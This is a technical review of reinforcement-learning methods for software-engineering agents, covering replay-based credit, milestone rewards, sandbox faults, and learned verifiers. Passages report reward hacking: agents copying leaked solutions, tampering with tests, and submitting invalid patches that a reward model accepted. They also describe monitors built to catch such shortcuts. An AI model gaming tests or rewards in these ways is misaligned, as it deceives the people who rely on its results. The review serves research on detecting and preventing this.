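The comparison also favors the model's original action, because the alternative must be one the model did not choose. Li and colleagues logged 20,000 replays, and their averages imply a mean advantage of about +0.18 at the chosen steps. Only about 2% of all logged replays began with a valid action and succeeded where the original had failed. The method therefore probably helps little on tasks the model never solves. Even when an alternative succeeds on such a task, the update only discourages the original action, because Li and colleagues don't train on the successful branch.

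The method still improved Qwen3-14B on all three test sets, in averages of three training runs:

| Test set | GRPO | With replay | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.4% | 41.7% | 5.3 |
| SWE-bench Live (newer issues) | 31.1% | 35.9% | 4.8 |
| SWE-rebench (held-out tasks) | 27.9% | 32.6% | 4.7 |

Replay increased training compute by 71%, from 188 to 321 H100-hours. The extra compute alone does not explain the gain, since GRPO reached only 36.7% on SWE-bench Verified when it ran for as long on the same machine. Li and colleagues also tried using the replays to replace failed attempts with successful ones in the training data. In shorter runs with equal compute, this method scored 34.4%, compared with 36.2% for replay-based advantages and 33.3% for GRPO.

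The benefit depends on exact restoration with low overhead. In single short runs, the lead over GRPO disappeared when the overhead of restoring and replaying was four times as high. To make replays repeatable, Li and colleagues froze all package versions, recorded network responses and dropped tasks whose test results varied across three runs. The last step removed 6.8% of the SWE-Gym tasks and 9.4% of the SWE-rebench tasks.

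### SWE-MILE: rewards for partial progress

Replay uses only the final verdict, but a test suite produces a result for every test, and those results change as the agent works. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, turn such changes into rewards for single steps. They track two kinds of milestone:

- **Relevant files.** These are the files in the reference patch or in the dataset's own annotations. A file counts 0.2 once its path appears in search results and 1 once the agent has seen its contents. The file score is the average over all relevant files.
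- **Test results.** The test score is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass. If any pass-to-pass test is broken, it drops by 0.1 plus half the share of such tests that are broken.

A potential function Φ combines them into one measure of progress, and each step's reward is the change in that measure:

Φ = 0.05 × file score + 0.2 × test score

rₜ = Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁

Take a task with one relevant file, two fail-to-pass tests and 50 pass-to-pass tests:

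| Step | File score | Test score | Φ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search lists the file | 0.2 | 0 | 0.010 | +0.010 |
| Agent opens the file | 1 | 0 | 0.050 | +0.040 |
| Edit fixes one test and breaks another | 1 | 0.39 | 0.128 | +0.078 |
| Agent opens the file again | 1 | 0.39 | 0.128 | 0 |
| Edit fixes everything | 1 | 1 | 0.250 | +0.122 |

Opening the same file twice earns nothing extra. Breaking a test on purpose brings a penalty before its repair brings a reward.

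An early search may contribute to a later fix, so each step also receives a fifth of the rewards that follow it, reduced by 10% for every step of distance. In the example, this raises the credit for the search from 0.010 to about 0.046. Cui and colleagues add this credit to the ordinary advantage of the whole attempt, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is usually the larger of the two.

A second sandbox repeats each edit and runs the tests while the agent keeps working, so the agent doesn't have to wait for them. This added about 2 seconds per attempt. The agent never sees the test results.

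Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,952 Python tasks from SWE-rebench V2:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | Turns per attempt (Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 30.8% | 79.6 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 33.9% | 113.5 |
| SWE-MILE without milestones | 59.4% | 34.7% | 115.5 |
| File milestones only | 60.7% | 35.8% | 96.4 |
| Test milestones only | 62.0% | 38.0% | 87.3 |
| Both | 63.8% | 39.3% | 81.8 |

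The milestones account for 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the agent needed about 30% fewer turns. Each score comes from the best checkpoint the team evaluated, which probably inflates the scores of all the trained models a little.

Cui and colleagues also compared SWE-MILE with GiGPO and GraphGPO, which assign credit by finding states that several attempts share and comparing what happened afterward. GiGPO scored 58.4% and GraphGPO scored 59.9%. Different attempts at a repository task rarely pass through the same state. In a test on command-line tasks, *Credit Where It Matters* (2026) found that only 4 of 25 candidate states recurred.

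The running test record also allows a compromise in the dispute over how to treat unfinished attempts. If the agent fixes the bug at turn 50 but keeps working until it reaches the 200-turn limit, SWE-MILE gives it a reward of 50/200, or 0.25.

On bug-fixing tasks, however, SWE-MILE uses its milestones only when some attempts pass. If every attempt fails, it drops the whole group of attempts, as DAPO does, and may sample the task again later, even though the milestones could be used to distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts.

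### Whether milestones change the best policy

Extra rewards can lead a model to pursue the wrong goal. A theorem from 1999 by Ng, Harada and Russell gives a way to avoid this, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. If the extra reward for each step is

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount on future rewards, the policies that were best without it remain the best. With no discount, the extra rewards in an attempt add up to the final potential minus the initial one. If every attempt ends at the same potential, normally zero, the total is the same whatever the agent does.

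SWE-MILE doesn't meet this condition. Its potential ends at 0.25 after a complete fix and at 0.05 if the agent only read the right files. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that the guarantee fails when attempts end at different potentials. The theorem also doesn't cover the credit that SWE-MILE passes back to earlier steps. Tracking which files the agent has seen would not by itself break the guarantee, because *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the result to potentials that depend on past states. Cui and colleagues cite the theorem only as inspiration and don't claim its guarantee.

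Milestone rewards can favor a strategy that solves tasks less often. Suppose that one strategy solves a task in 10% of attempts and fixes no tests in the rest, while another solves it in 5% of attempts and fixes half the tests in the rest. If the agent reads the relevant files under both strategies, the average reward including milestones is 0.17 for the first and about 0.21 for the second.

The small weights limit this risk. An attempt that passes within the turn limit earns at least 1.2 in total, and a failed one earns less than 0.25. Scores fell when Cui and colleagues made the weights too large.

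### Different needs, and a shared weakness

| | Agent-RLVR | Counterfactual Rollout Replay | SWE-MILE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra information | Hints from a stronger model that sees the reference patch | None | A list of relevant files |
| Extra demand on the environment | A fresh start for the second attempt | Exact restoration at any step | Separate test results and a second sandbox |
| If every attempt fails | A hinted attempt may succeed | A replay can mark an action as bad | The group is dropped |

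Replay is the easiest method to apply to a new collection of tasks because it needs no reference patch during training, but the tasks' environments must restore reliably. SWE-MILE's file list comes from one solution, so an agent that fixes the bug elsewhere may miss up to 0.05 of credit. SWE-MILE's test score also weights all fail-to-pass tests equally, so an agent can earn as much for fixing a trivial case as for fixing the main fault.

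Unfair tests are a problem for all of these methods. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, an edit failed because of a typo in an error message. A replay with the expected message passed, so the edit received a penalty of −1. An equally good message with different wording would have received the same penalty. SWE-Gym, the source of most of the training tasks, has many unfair tests.

Hints could make this worse, because a hint writer who has read the reference patch can reveal a function name or message that the issue never mentions. The hinted attempt then passes, and the model learns to produce a detail it had no way of knowing. Ordinary GRPO avoids this problem because tasks on which every attempt fails provide no training signal. Many of those tasks are flawed, so a team that wants to recover them should check the tasks' tests first.

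## KAT-Coder-V2.5: when the sandbox returns wrong rewards

Even a task with fair tests produces a wrong reward if the machine running them malfunctions. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, ran into this problem while training its coding agents. Its *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100,000 runnable environments, about 40 times the number of tasks in SWE-Gym. In the team's July 2026 comparison of five models, KAT-Coder-V2.5 solved 65.2% of SWE-bench Pro, second to Claude Opus 4.8, which solved 69.2%.

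### How AutoBuilder checks an installation

Kuaishou's automatic pipeline, AutoBuilder, uses two agents. A build agent reads a repository and writes a script that installs the project and runs its tests from a clean copy. A verification agent runs the script in an isolated sandbox and reports the details of any problem to the build agent, which then revises the script.

A test command can finish without an error even though it ran few of the intended tests. For example, a test file that needs a missing library may never load. The verification agent therefore reads the test tool's structured results instead of exit codes or log messages. It accepts an environment only if the tool found and loaded more than 90% of the expected tests and repeated runs give the same results. Some tests may still be missing, so an agent could break a feature that only those tests cover.

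The build agent starts from a prepared base environment and templates for different languages, and can search a library of earlier successful set-ups. These aids raised its success rate from 16.5% to 57.2% and led to the 100,000 environments, which cover 12 languages. The 57.2% is not comparable with SWE-rebench V2's 7%, which is the share of candidate pull requests that became tasks.

To avoid vague issues, a model writes new task descriptions from the reference patch and the tests. Each description lists the required behavior and any names the solution must use. The pipeline also applies the developers' dependency updates in advance when those updates are not part of the programming problem.

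### Faults in one attempt out of six

Early training runs of the previous model, KAT-Coder-V2, often crashed or showed very slow growth in reward. The team first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting its settings and trying variants. It then audited a sample of attempts and found that about 16% contained at least one fault caused by the sandbox rather than the model.

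| Fault | Effect | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disks | Sandboxes became so slow that attempts timed out | 6–7% of attempts | below 1% |
| Wrong environment variables | Grading programs returned wrong verdicts | 6–7% of samples | below 1% |
| All sandbox faults | | about 16% | below 2% |

The disks filled up because training downloads many large container images at once. At peak times the disks were about 95% full, and the machines were deleting old files almost continuously. The sandbox service now removes images early if the next training steps are unlikely to need them, which keeps the disks about 60% full.

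Kuaishou's start-up code for remote sandboxes overwrote some of the system's own environment variables, which are named settings that programs read from the operating system. Some grading programs then read the wrong values.

In the worst cases, a fault in the sandbox software left about 40 observations in a row empty, and the agent kept issuing commands without seeing their output. Even an accurate verdict is misleading here, because training then rewards or penalizes choices the agent made without that information.

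After the repairs, training collapsed about a tenth as often. The team was also adding training data and new kinds of supervision, so the repairs may not explain the whole improvement.

### What a flipped verdict does to a group

The damage is easiest to see in GRPO. The table shows the advantages in groups of eight attempts.

| Correct attempts | Sandbox error | Advantages of correctly judged attempts | Advantages of misjudged attempts |
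|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Correct +2.65, wrong −0.38 | – |
| 1 | The correct attempt counts as a failure | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | One wrong attempt counts as a pass | Correct +1.73, wrong −0.58 | +1.73 |
| 1 | Both of these errors | −0.38 | Correct −0.38, wrong +2.65 |
| 8 | One correct attempt counts as a failure | +0.38 | −2.65 |

In the last row, the model has mastered the task, yet one correct solution gets a very large penalty. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation shrinks the numbers but doesn't change their signs. The formula in *One to More, More to One* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), used to train agents at Alibaba, gives the misjudged attempt −1 and each of the others about +0.14.

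A modest error rate affects many groups. If each sandbox verdict has an independent 6.5% chance of being wrong, about 42% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one wrong verdict. At a 1% error rate, the share falls to about 8%.

Wrong verdicts distort rewards most on hard tasks. Suppose a model solves a task 5% of the time and the sandbox misjudges 6.5% of both correct and wrong attempts. Then about 4.7% of all attempts are correct and pass, and 6.2% are wrong but pass, so more than half of the rewards go to wrong solutions.

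*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a formula for the average gap between the advantages of correct and wrong attempts under GRPO:

gap = (1 − false-pass rate − false-failure rate) / σ

σ is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. With both error rates at 6.5%, the gap for a task the model solves half the time shrinks by 13%, from 2.00 to 1.74. For the task with a 5% success rate, it shrinks by 39%, from 4.59 to 2.80.

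Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of such errors on short Python problems by flipping test results. With correct results, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a final score of 0.884. Flipping the results for whole groups 10% of the time left the score at 0.883, while flipping the results for 10% of individual attempts lowered it to 0.863. The last figure is based on only two runs.

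Reward errors that affect a whole group of attempts do less damage than errors in single attempts, because they reverse every advantage in the group at once. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average advantage still points in the right direction and keeps 80% of its size. An error in one attempt distorts its comparison with the others in the group. Sandbox faults such as timeouts often hit a single attempt, so they are closer to this more harmful type.

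Still, these losses are small, so random flips alone may not explain Kuaishou's training collapses. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to exploit can stop progress or cause a collapse. Some of Kuaishou's faults were probably not random. For example, a slow sandbox is more likely to cut off a long attempt than a short one, which could teach the model to stop too early.

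### Removing faulty attempts before scoring

A team can't prevent every fault, so it needs a rule for the attempts that faults spoil. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes one for agents that operate simulated apps by writing code. An attempt that times out counts as a failure if the agent wrote an endless loop, but if the server caused the timeout, the attempt is dropped before the group's mean and standard deviation are calculated.

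It matters whether training drops a crashed attempt before or after computing the advantages. Take the group in which all eight attempts are correct but one crashes. If the crash counts as a failure and training drops that attempt only afterward, the other seven still get an advantage of +0.38 each, even though no attempt was wrong. If training drops the crashed attempt first, the remaining rewards are equal and every advantage is zero.

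Before the researchers stabilized their servers, training runs leveled off at a success rate of about 47%, while comparable runs afterward reached 73–74%. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and the difference combines the effects of fewer wrong verdicts and fewer lost attempts. The rule also depends on guessing whether the server or the agent caused a fault. If a team blames the server for crashes the agent caused, the agent escapes a penalty it should have received.

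*iCoder-27B* (2026), which describes a model for industrial programming, uses a closed list of system faults for this reason. Only faults on the list lead to a retry, and all other execution failures count against the model. Training ignores attempts that never get a verdict.

Checking tasks in advance can catch other errors. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sandman*, describe a sandbox service at Amazon that created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. They ran the reference patches for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified under different conditions, and the verdict changed for 15 tasks. Blocking outgoing network traffic changed 11 of those verdicts, so this common precaution against cheating can itself cause wrong verdicts.

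Before training, Amazon's system therefore uses the run's exact settings to confirm that each reference patch passes and that an empty patch fails. The empty patch passed on two of the Verified tasks. The system also checks settings such as the memory limit, time zone and network access each time before it grades.

### A critic that sees the result

Kuaishou trains with PPO, which needs a critic, a second model that predicts the reward. One reason for choosing PPO is that many harnesses replace a long history with a summary or hand part of the work to another agent, which splits one attempt into several training samples with different starting points. It is then unclear which samples a group-based method should compare.

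The critic estimates the expected reward at each point in an attempt. PPO compares successive estimates:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ, cₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward for step *t*, V is the critic's estimate, γ is the discount on future rewards, sₜ is what the agent has seen so far and cₜ is extra information for the critic. The advantage of a step is its own δ plus a weighted sum of the δs of later steps, with smaller weights for steps further away.

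Suppose there is no discount and no reward until the end of the attempt. If an edit raises the critic's estimate from 0.3 to 0.7, its δ is +0.4. If a later edit breaks something and the estimate drops to 0.2, its δ is −0.5. PPO can therefore treat good and bad steps in the same attempt differently, provided the critic's estimates are accurate.

Accurate estimates are hard to make from a half-finished repair, so Kuaishou gives its critic information that becomes available only afterwards. This can include later turns, test results, details of the final patch and the final verdict. The agent never sees this information, and the team discards the critic after training.

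Too much hindsight could keep the agent from learning anything from a successful attempt. If the critic learned only to copy the final verdict, it would estimate 1 at every step of that attempt (ignoring the discount), and every δ would be zero.

A critic with hindsight also loses a mathematical guarantee, because it is given the result of the attempt it evaluates. Subtracting a baseline leaves the average policy gradient unchanged if the baseline doesn't depend on the action being evaluated. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues meet this condition by comparing each attempt with the mean of the others. Liufu and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the guarantee, because it adds second attempts only after failures.

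Kuaishou's reward curve rises steadily, but the team reports no comparison with an ordinary critic, so it hasn't shown that hindsight helps. Alibaba's team trains without a critic, arguing that learning to predict rewards is itself difficult when a long attempt produces only one final result.

### Varied harnesses and drifting tokens

A model trained in only one harness may learn that harness's conventions instead of general repair skills. In another team's harness, for example, DeepSWE scored about six points below its published result. Kuaishou therefore trains its model in several harnesses. Mini-swe-agent is simple and keeps the full history, while others, such as Claude Code, Codex and OpenHands, offer different tools and often shorten or rearrange the history.

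The team also changes tool names and output formats in its training data and inserts faults such as missing dependencies, temporary command failures and cut-off output. Unlike the faults the team worked to remove, these are ones the agent can notice and work around, and they are not meant to affect the final verdict.

Converting between tokens and text can cause another hidden error. A model might generate "unhappy" as the tokens "un" and "happy". If the harness returns the word as plain text, the software may split it differently on the next turn, for instance into "unhapp" and "y". Training would then adjust the probabilities of tokens the model never chose. The team found this mismatch in roughly 40% of samples from tasks of about 200 turns, and fixed it by bypassing the usual chat interface and keeping the exact tokens the model generated.

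### Partial credit and hints for near misses

Kuaishou's main reward is the usual all-or-nothing test result. Any attempt can also receive smaller penalties for faults such as malformed tool calls, repeated text and leftover temporary files. Failed attempts can earn partial credit for passing some of the tests or finding the right files.

The file score, called F₂, combines precision *P*, the share of retrieved files that are relevant, with recall *R*, the share of relevant files that the agent retrieved:

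F₂ = 5PR / (4P + R)

The formula gives more weight to recall. If two files are relevant, an agent that opens both along with eight irrelevant ones scores 0.56. An agent that opens one of the two and nothing else gets the same score.

An untouched project already passes all its pass-to-pass tests, so partial credit for passing tests could reward an agent that changes nothing. Kuaishou describes its partial credit as a reward for measurable progress without new faults, which should exclude such an agent. The team doesn't publish the weights of these rewards or a test of their effect.

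For tasks that the model never solves, the team uses hints to collect training examples. The hints describe what to inspect or verify, such as an important test condition, without giving the solution. They raised the success rate on these tasks from zero to roughly 20%.

Agent-RLVR trains on the hinted attempts themselves. Kuaishou instead keeps the successful patch and generates a new attempt to train on, which reaches that patch from the original task description. Kuaishou discards this attempt if it fails the tests or reveals the hint. The new reasoning may still be partly artificial, since the patch was already known when the model wrote it.

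### Passing the tests without solving the task

Even when the sandbox is accurate and the tests are fair, an agent can pass the tests without solving the task. Tests check a limited number of cases, so a patch can pass them and still be wrong on others. They also check only the final code, so a copied patch earns the same reward as one the agent worked out.

AutoBuilder therefore removes traces of the solution, including the project's saved history, which may contain the developers' fix. Alibaba's team also removes later history and applies each patch to a fresh copy of the project before testing, so changes to the agent's sandbox can't affect the test results.

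Shortcuts can become common when traces of the solution remain. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that during an early run, agents used exposed solutions in about 12% of attempts at one family of feature-building tasks. These made up 43% of the rewarded attempts. They then removed the leaks they had identified.

Wrong fixes that pass the tests are less common but still significant. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined attempts that had passed the tests in three public training sets, including those of SWE-smith and R2E-Gym, and found that roughly 2% to 7% were wrong. These rates are approximate because AI models made the final judgments and disagreed on some cases.

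Removing traces of the solution isn't enough if an agent can find it elsewhere. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team studied attempts in environments after removing the known leaks. Agents retrieved material containing the solution in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72% of those attempts passed, compared with 60% overall. Tampering with the tests no longer helped, since attempts in which agents tried it passed less often than average.

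The Qwen team then added a monitor that reads the whole attempt and reduces the reward for suspicious steps. An AI reviewer regularly examines new attempts and adds any new kind of shortcut to the monitor's list. The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Training | Passed without a detected shortcut | Passed with a detected shortcut | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 40.2% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
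| Tests and monitor | 60.5% | 0.6% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor scores nearly eight points higher on test results alone, although it solved far fewer tasks honestly. The true difference in honest solutions may be smaller than the table shows, because the same monitor guided the training and measured the result, and any shortcut it can't detect counts as an honest pass.

Kuaishou also uses more than the test result to select attempts for training. Fixed rules first remove invalid or exploitative attempts. The rest get process scores for qualities such as how well the agent explored the project, followed the specification and checked its fix. The team removes or down-weights successes that relied on shortcuts, and sends promising failures to the hint procedure.

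During reinforcement learning, a judge model adds a similar assessment based on a written list of good and bad practices. The judge did not apply the list reliably at first, so the team trained it on human-labeled attempts, rewarding it for each real violation it found and penalizing it for each false report.

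## SWE-World and SWE-RM: models that stand in for tests

Kuaishou's judge model adds its assessment to real test results. A learned model can also replace the test run, which would avoid the work of installing old projects and the faults of the machines that run them. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained agents this way. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) kept the tests and added a learned score that distinguishes between attempts with the same test result.

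### What SWE-World runs and what it predicts

An agent can search and edit files without installing the project's dependencies, so SWE-World runs these actions in a simple sandbox. Only commands that run the project's code, such as a script that reproduces the bug or a call to the test tool pytest, need the dependencies. For those commands, a language model called the transition model predicts the printed output, error messages and exit code.

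When the agent submits its patch, a second model, the reward model, replaces the test run. It writes a report predicting which tests will pass and then gives the usual reward of 1 or 0.

Both models receive the issue, the agent's changes, the command and the code that the command would run. They also receive the reference patch, which the agent never does. This makes prediction easier, because a model can compare the agent's patch with one known to work. It may also make the models less reliable on correct fixes that look very different from the human-written reference, which is a weakness of the similarity reward in SWE-RL.

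Sun and colleagues trained both models on real test runs. They had two other strong models, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, attempt tasks from SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench in ordinary containers, and recorded what each command printed and whether the final tests passed. This gave 26,000 examples for the transition model and 21,000 for the reward model. Failed attempts were as useful as successful ones because both show how code behaves.

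Another model then wrote the reasoning for each example. It was given the real result but had to write as if it were predicting it. Training on this reasoning raised the reward model's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2% on 4,000 test examples, but it hardly helped the transition model. An agent can often recover from a slightly wrong error message, but one misjudged test reverses the whole reward.

### How accurate the predictions are

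To evaluate the transition model, Sun and colleagues had MiniMax-M2.1 attempt SWE-bench Verified with different sources of command output. They scored the final patches by running real tests.

| Source of command output | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Real containers | 68.4% |
| Transition model, 72 billion parameters | 60.2% |
| GLM-4.7, prompted without special training | 59.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, prompted without special training | 56.2% |
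| Transition model, 32 billion parameters | 55.2% |

The agent scored at least eight points lower with predicted output than with real output. It scored lowest with the smaller transition model, which Sun and colleagues used to train their agents. The smaller reward model judged 75.4% of attempts correctly, and the larger one 77.0%.

### Agents trained on predicted results

To collect data for supervised fine-tuning, Sun and colleagues had GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 attempt tasks inside SWE-World and kept 5,700 trajectories that the reward model accepted. They then trained the agent by reinforcement learning with a form of GRPO, using SWE-World's two models instead of containers.

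The closest comparison is *SWE-Master*, which comes from the same laboratory and uses the same base models and harness and nearly the same reinforcement-learning settings, but with real containers. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent size (parameters) | Execution during training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Predicted | 25.6% | 30.0% | 4.4 |
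| 4 billion | Real | 27.6% | 33.4% | 5.8 |
| 32 billion | Predicted | 52.0% | 55.0% | 3.0 |
| 32 billion | Real | 57.8% | 61.4% | 3.6 |

Reinforcement learning on predicted results produced about four-fifths of the gain from real ones. The agents trained on real results also started from higher scores, but they had been fine-tuned on more data. In a closer comparison without reinforcement learning, an agent fine-tuned on 5,700 trajectories from SWE-World scored 52.2%, and one fine-tuned on the same number from real containers scored 51.4%. The difference is only four tasks, so the predictions seem to have done no harm at this stage. Fine-tuning trains the agent to copy a strong model's actions and leaves command output out of the loss, so errors in that output probably have little effect.

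Sun and colleagues also report a score of 68.2% when the reward model chooses among eight attempts per task, compared with about 59.5% for two verifiers from earlier projects. However, the input they describe for the reward model includes the reference patch and the hidden tests. An open bug has no reference patch, so this result is weak evidence of how well the model would choose in practice.

### Pull requests that nobody has built

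Pipelines like SWE-rebench V2 discard pull requests that won't run, but many of these might become usable if a model can predict their test results. Sun and colleagues therefore collected 16,550 new tasks from 3,763 Python repositories without installing any of the projects. They chose the tasks by simple rules, such as a minimum length for the issue text and a maximum patch size.

There is little evidence that these tasks help. Reinforcement learning used only the three older datasets, all of which have working containers. The new tasks were used only for fine-tuning, mixed with the old ones, and no experiment isolates their effect. Nobody tried to build the projects, so some of them may run.

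The new tasks also lack the usual checks. Each lists an average of about two fail-to-pass tests and 42 pass-to-pass tests. Sun and colleagues don't explain in their description of the dataset how they made these lists without running the tests. If a list is wrong, the reward model predicts the results of the wrong tests. There is also no way to measure the reward model's accuracy on a project that can't run.

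### Why a verdict can't rank attempts

SWE-RM addresses a different problem, which is that tests can give the same reward to patches of different quality. Two patches that pass the tests both get a reward of 1, even if one fixes the cause of a bug and the other handles only the case in the test. Two failed patches both get 0, even if one has a single small mistake and the other edits the wrong file. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) points out that such a reward gives no extra credit for efficient work or a better patch.

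Shum and colleagues trained a model to read an agent's whole trajectory and final patch and answer whether the attempt succeeded. As in SWE-Gym's verifier, the score *s* is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". The model has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. They trained it on about 100,000 trajectories, labeled by running fail-to-pass tests. It can read 256,000 tokens. With a limit of 32,000, common in earlier verifiers, it could have scored only 12.5% of the test attempts.

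The reward in training combines the score with the test result:

r = 1 + s if the tests pass

r = −0.5 + s if the attempt is unfinished

r = s otherwise

Two passing attempts with scores of 0.9 and 0.4 now get rewards of 1.9 and 1.4, while two attempts that finished but failed, with scores of 0.6 and 0.1, get rewards equal to their scores. A failure therefore can't get a higher reward than a pass.

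The score has far more influence when every attempt in a group fails. Shum and colleagues divide by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, so only the relative differences within a group matter. If four failed attempts score 0.12, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, the first gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same values as if one attempt had passed and three had failed. A difference of 0.02, which may be noise, affects the update as much as a real success.

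Using more detail from the real tests is another way to tell failed attempts apart. *CodeLift* (2026) does this but warns against simply rewarding the share of tests that pass, because pass-to-pass tests usually far outnumber fail-to-pass tests.

### A good selector can be a bad reward

A verifier that chooses among finished attempts only has to give a correct one the highest score. Reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt, so mistakes further down the ranking matter too. The table shows the scores that two made-up verifiers give the same four attempts. Both would select attempt 1, which is correct.

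| Attempt | Correct | Score from verifier X | Advantage | Score from verifier Y | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | +1.13 | 0.9 | +1.15 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.8 | +0.85 | 0.2 | −1.15 |
| 3 | No | 0.2 | −0.85 | 0.8 | +0.82 |
| 4 | No | 0.1 | −1.13 | 0.3 | −0.82 |

X and Y select attempts equally well, but using Y as a reward penalizes a correct attempt more than any other and reinforces a wrong one.

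Shum and colleagues observed this with two of their early verifiers, which improved an agent's score by 4.7 and 4.5 points when used to choose among its attempts. Training went smoothly with the first as the reward but became unstable and collapsed with the second.

They explain the difference with two further measures. The first, AUC, measures how well a verifier tells correct attempts from wrong ones. It is the probability that a random correct attempt scores higher than a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The better verifier's AUC was 0.095 higher than the other's. The second is calibration, or how closely the scores match the real success rates. For example, about 70% of the attempts that score about 0.7 should be correct. The better verifier's average calibration error was about a third of the other's.

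Since the two verifiers differed in both accuracy and calibration, the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. Accuracy is the more convincing explanation. A verifier that gives every attempt a score of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated if 30% of them succeed, but the agent learns nothing from it. And if a verifier's scores are all too high by the same amount, subtracting the group's mean removes the error. Calibration errors do harm when they vary between attempts at the same task.

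Shum and colleagues calculate AUC over attempts at all tasks together, so a verifier can score well partly by recognizing easy tasks. That ability doesn't help with GRPO or the related method they use, because both compare only attempts at the same task.

### Tests alone, the model alone and both

Shum and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on tasks from SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench with different rewards. The model scored 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified when trained with tests alone, and 54.8% when trained with both tests and SWE-RM. With SWE-RM alone, the agent improved faster at first but did less well later, probably because SWE-RM's errors limited what the agent could learn. The table gives the results on four other benchmarks.

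| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| A poorly calibrated model alone | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

Combining SWE-RM with tests gave the best results in every evaluation, beating tests alone by 1.5 to 3 points. SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone, which is surprising because it ranks a wrong attempt above a correct one in more than a fifth of comparisons.

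Some details of the experiment favor the learned score. The test reward used only fail-to-pass tests, so a patch that broke an old feature could still earn it, and SWE-RM may have caught some of those patches. The combined reward also lowers the value of unfinished attempts, which could explain part of its lead. Still, the result agrees with *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey that recommends basing the reward on execution and adding learned signals.

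### Errors that an agent can learn to exploit

A learned reward model is fixed and makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning favors whatever scores well, including attempts that exploit those mistakes. Sun and colleagues saw this when they trained an agent with a reward model that had not learned to reason before giving its verdict. After about 20 steps, the agent's attempts suddenly became much shorter. It had learned to submit quick, invalid patches, which the reward model often accepted.

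The version with reasoning did not collapse, but it also makes many mistakes. Its published accuracy figures imply that it accepts about 27% of wrong patches and rejects 23% of correct ones. If these rates also hold on hard tasks, nearly nine in ten rewards go to wrong patches on a task the agent solves 5% of the time, and about a quarter do on a task it solves half the time. The agent still improved on real tests, which suggests that most of these errors were too irregular for it to exploit during the run.

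Longer training would be a harder trial for these stand-in models. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as the model being trained improves, so developers have to keep updating the reward. Real tests have the same problem, as the shortcuts in the Qwen team's own runs show. But tests at least run the code, so a patch can't pass merely by looking right.

The agent also changes during training, so its attempts begin to differ from those the reward model was trained on. More varied training data helps. In Shum and colleagues' experiments, verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories sometimes selected worse patches as the number of candidates grew. This was probably because a larger pool contained more unfamiliar attempts, and a single wrong patch with a very high score is enough to make the selection wrong. The calibration error was seven times as large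 with 500 training examples as with 100,000.

Correcting a reward model for such drift requires new attempts with reliable labels, and both projects got their labels by running tests. These models therefore depend on the runnable tasks that earlier teams built. Building a transition model for Java would probably first require many Java projects that run.

*MLE-World* (2026) predicts the results of machine-learning experiments and actually runs the program when the prediction is uncertain. The same approach could limit the damage from wrong predictions in repository tasks, but not for projects that nobody can install.

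### A larger simulator

Later simulators were trained on much more data. The models in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions, including command-line and software-engineering work. A judge scored their predictions against the real output. On software-engineering tasks, the larger model scored 68.5 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 66.3, so even the best model's predictions were far from exact.

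The Qwen team found that a simulator works well only if it gets a detailed description of the starting state, such as the installed packages and the files on disk. SWE-World's transition model gets no list of installed packages, so it would be unlikely to predict a failure like the one a new version of Jinja2 caused in old copies of Sphinx.

Training in the Qwen simulator improved agents on office-style computer tasks and web search, but the team doesn't report using it to train an agent for repository repair. In search, an agent trained on simulated results scored 50.3%, against 45.6% for one trained with a live search engine, because the team could instruct the simulator to create difficult situations. A simulator for repositories could likewise be told to simulate a full disk or a failed download.

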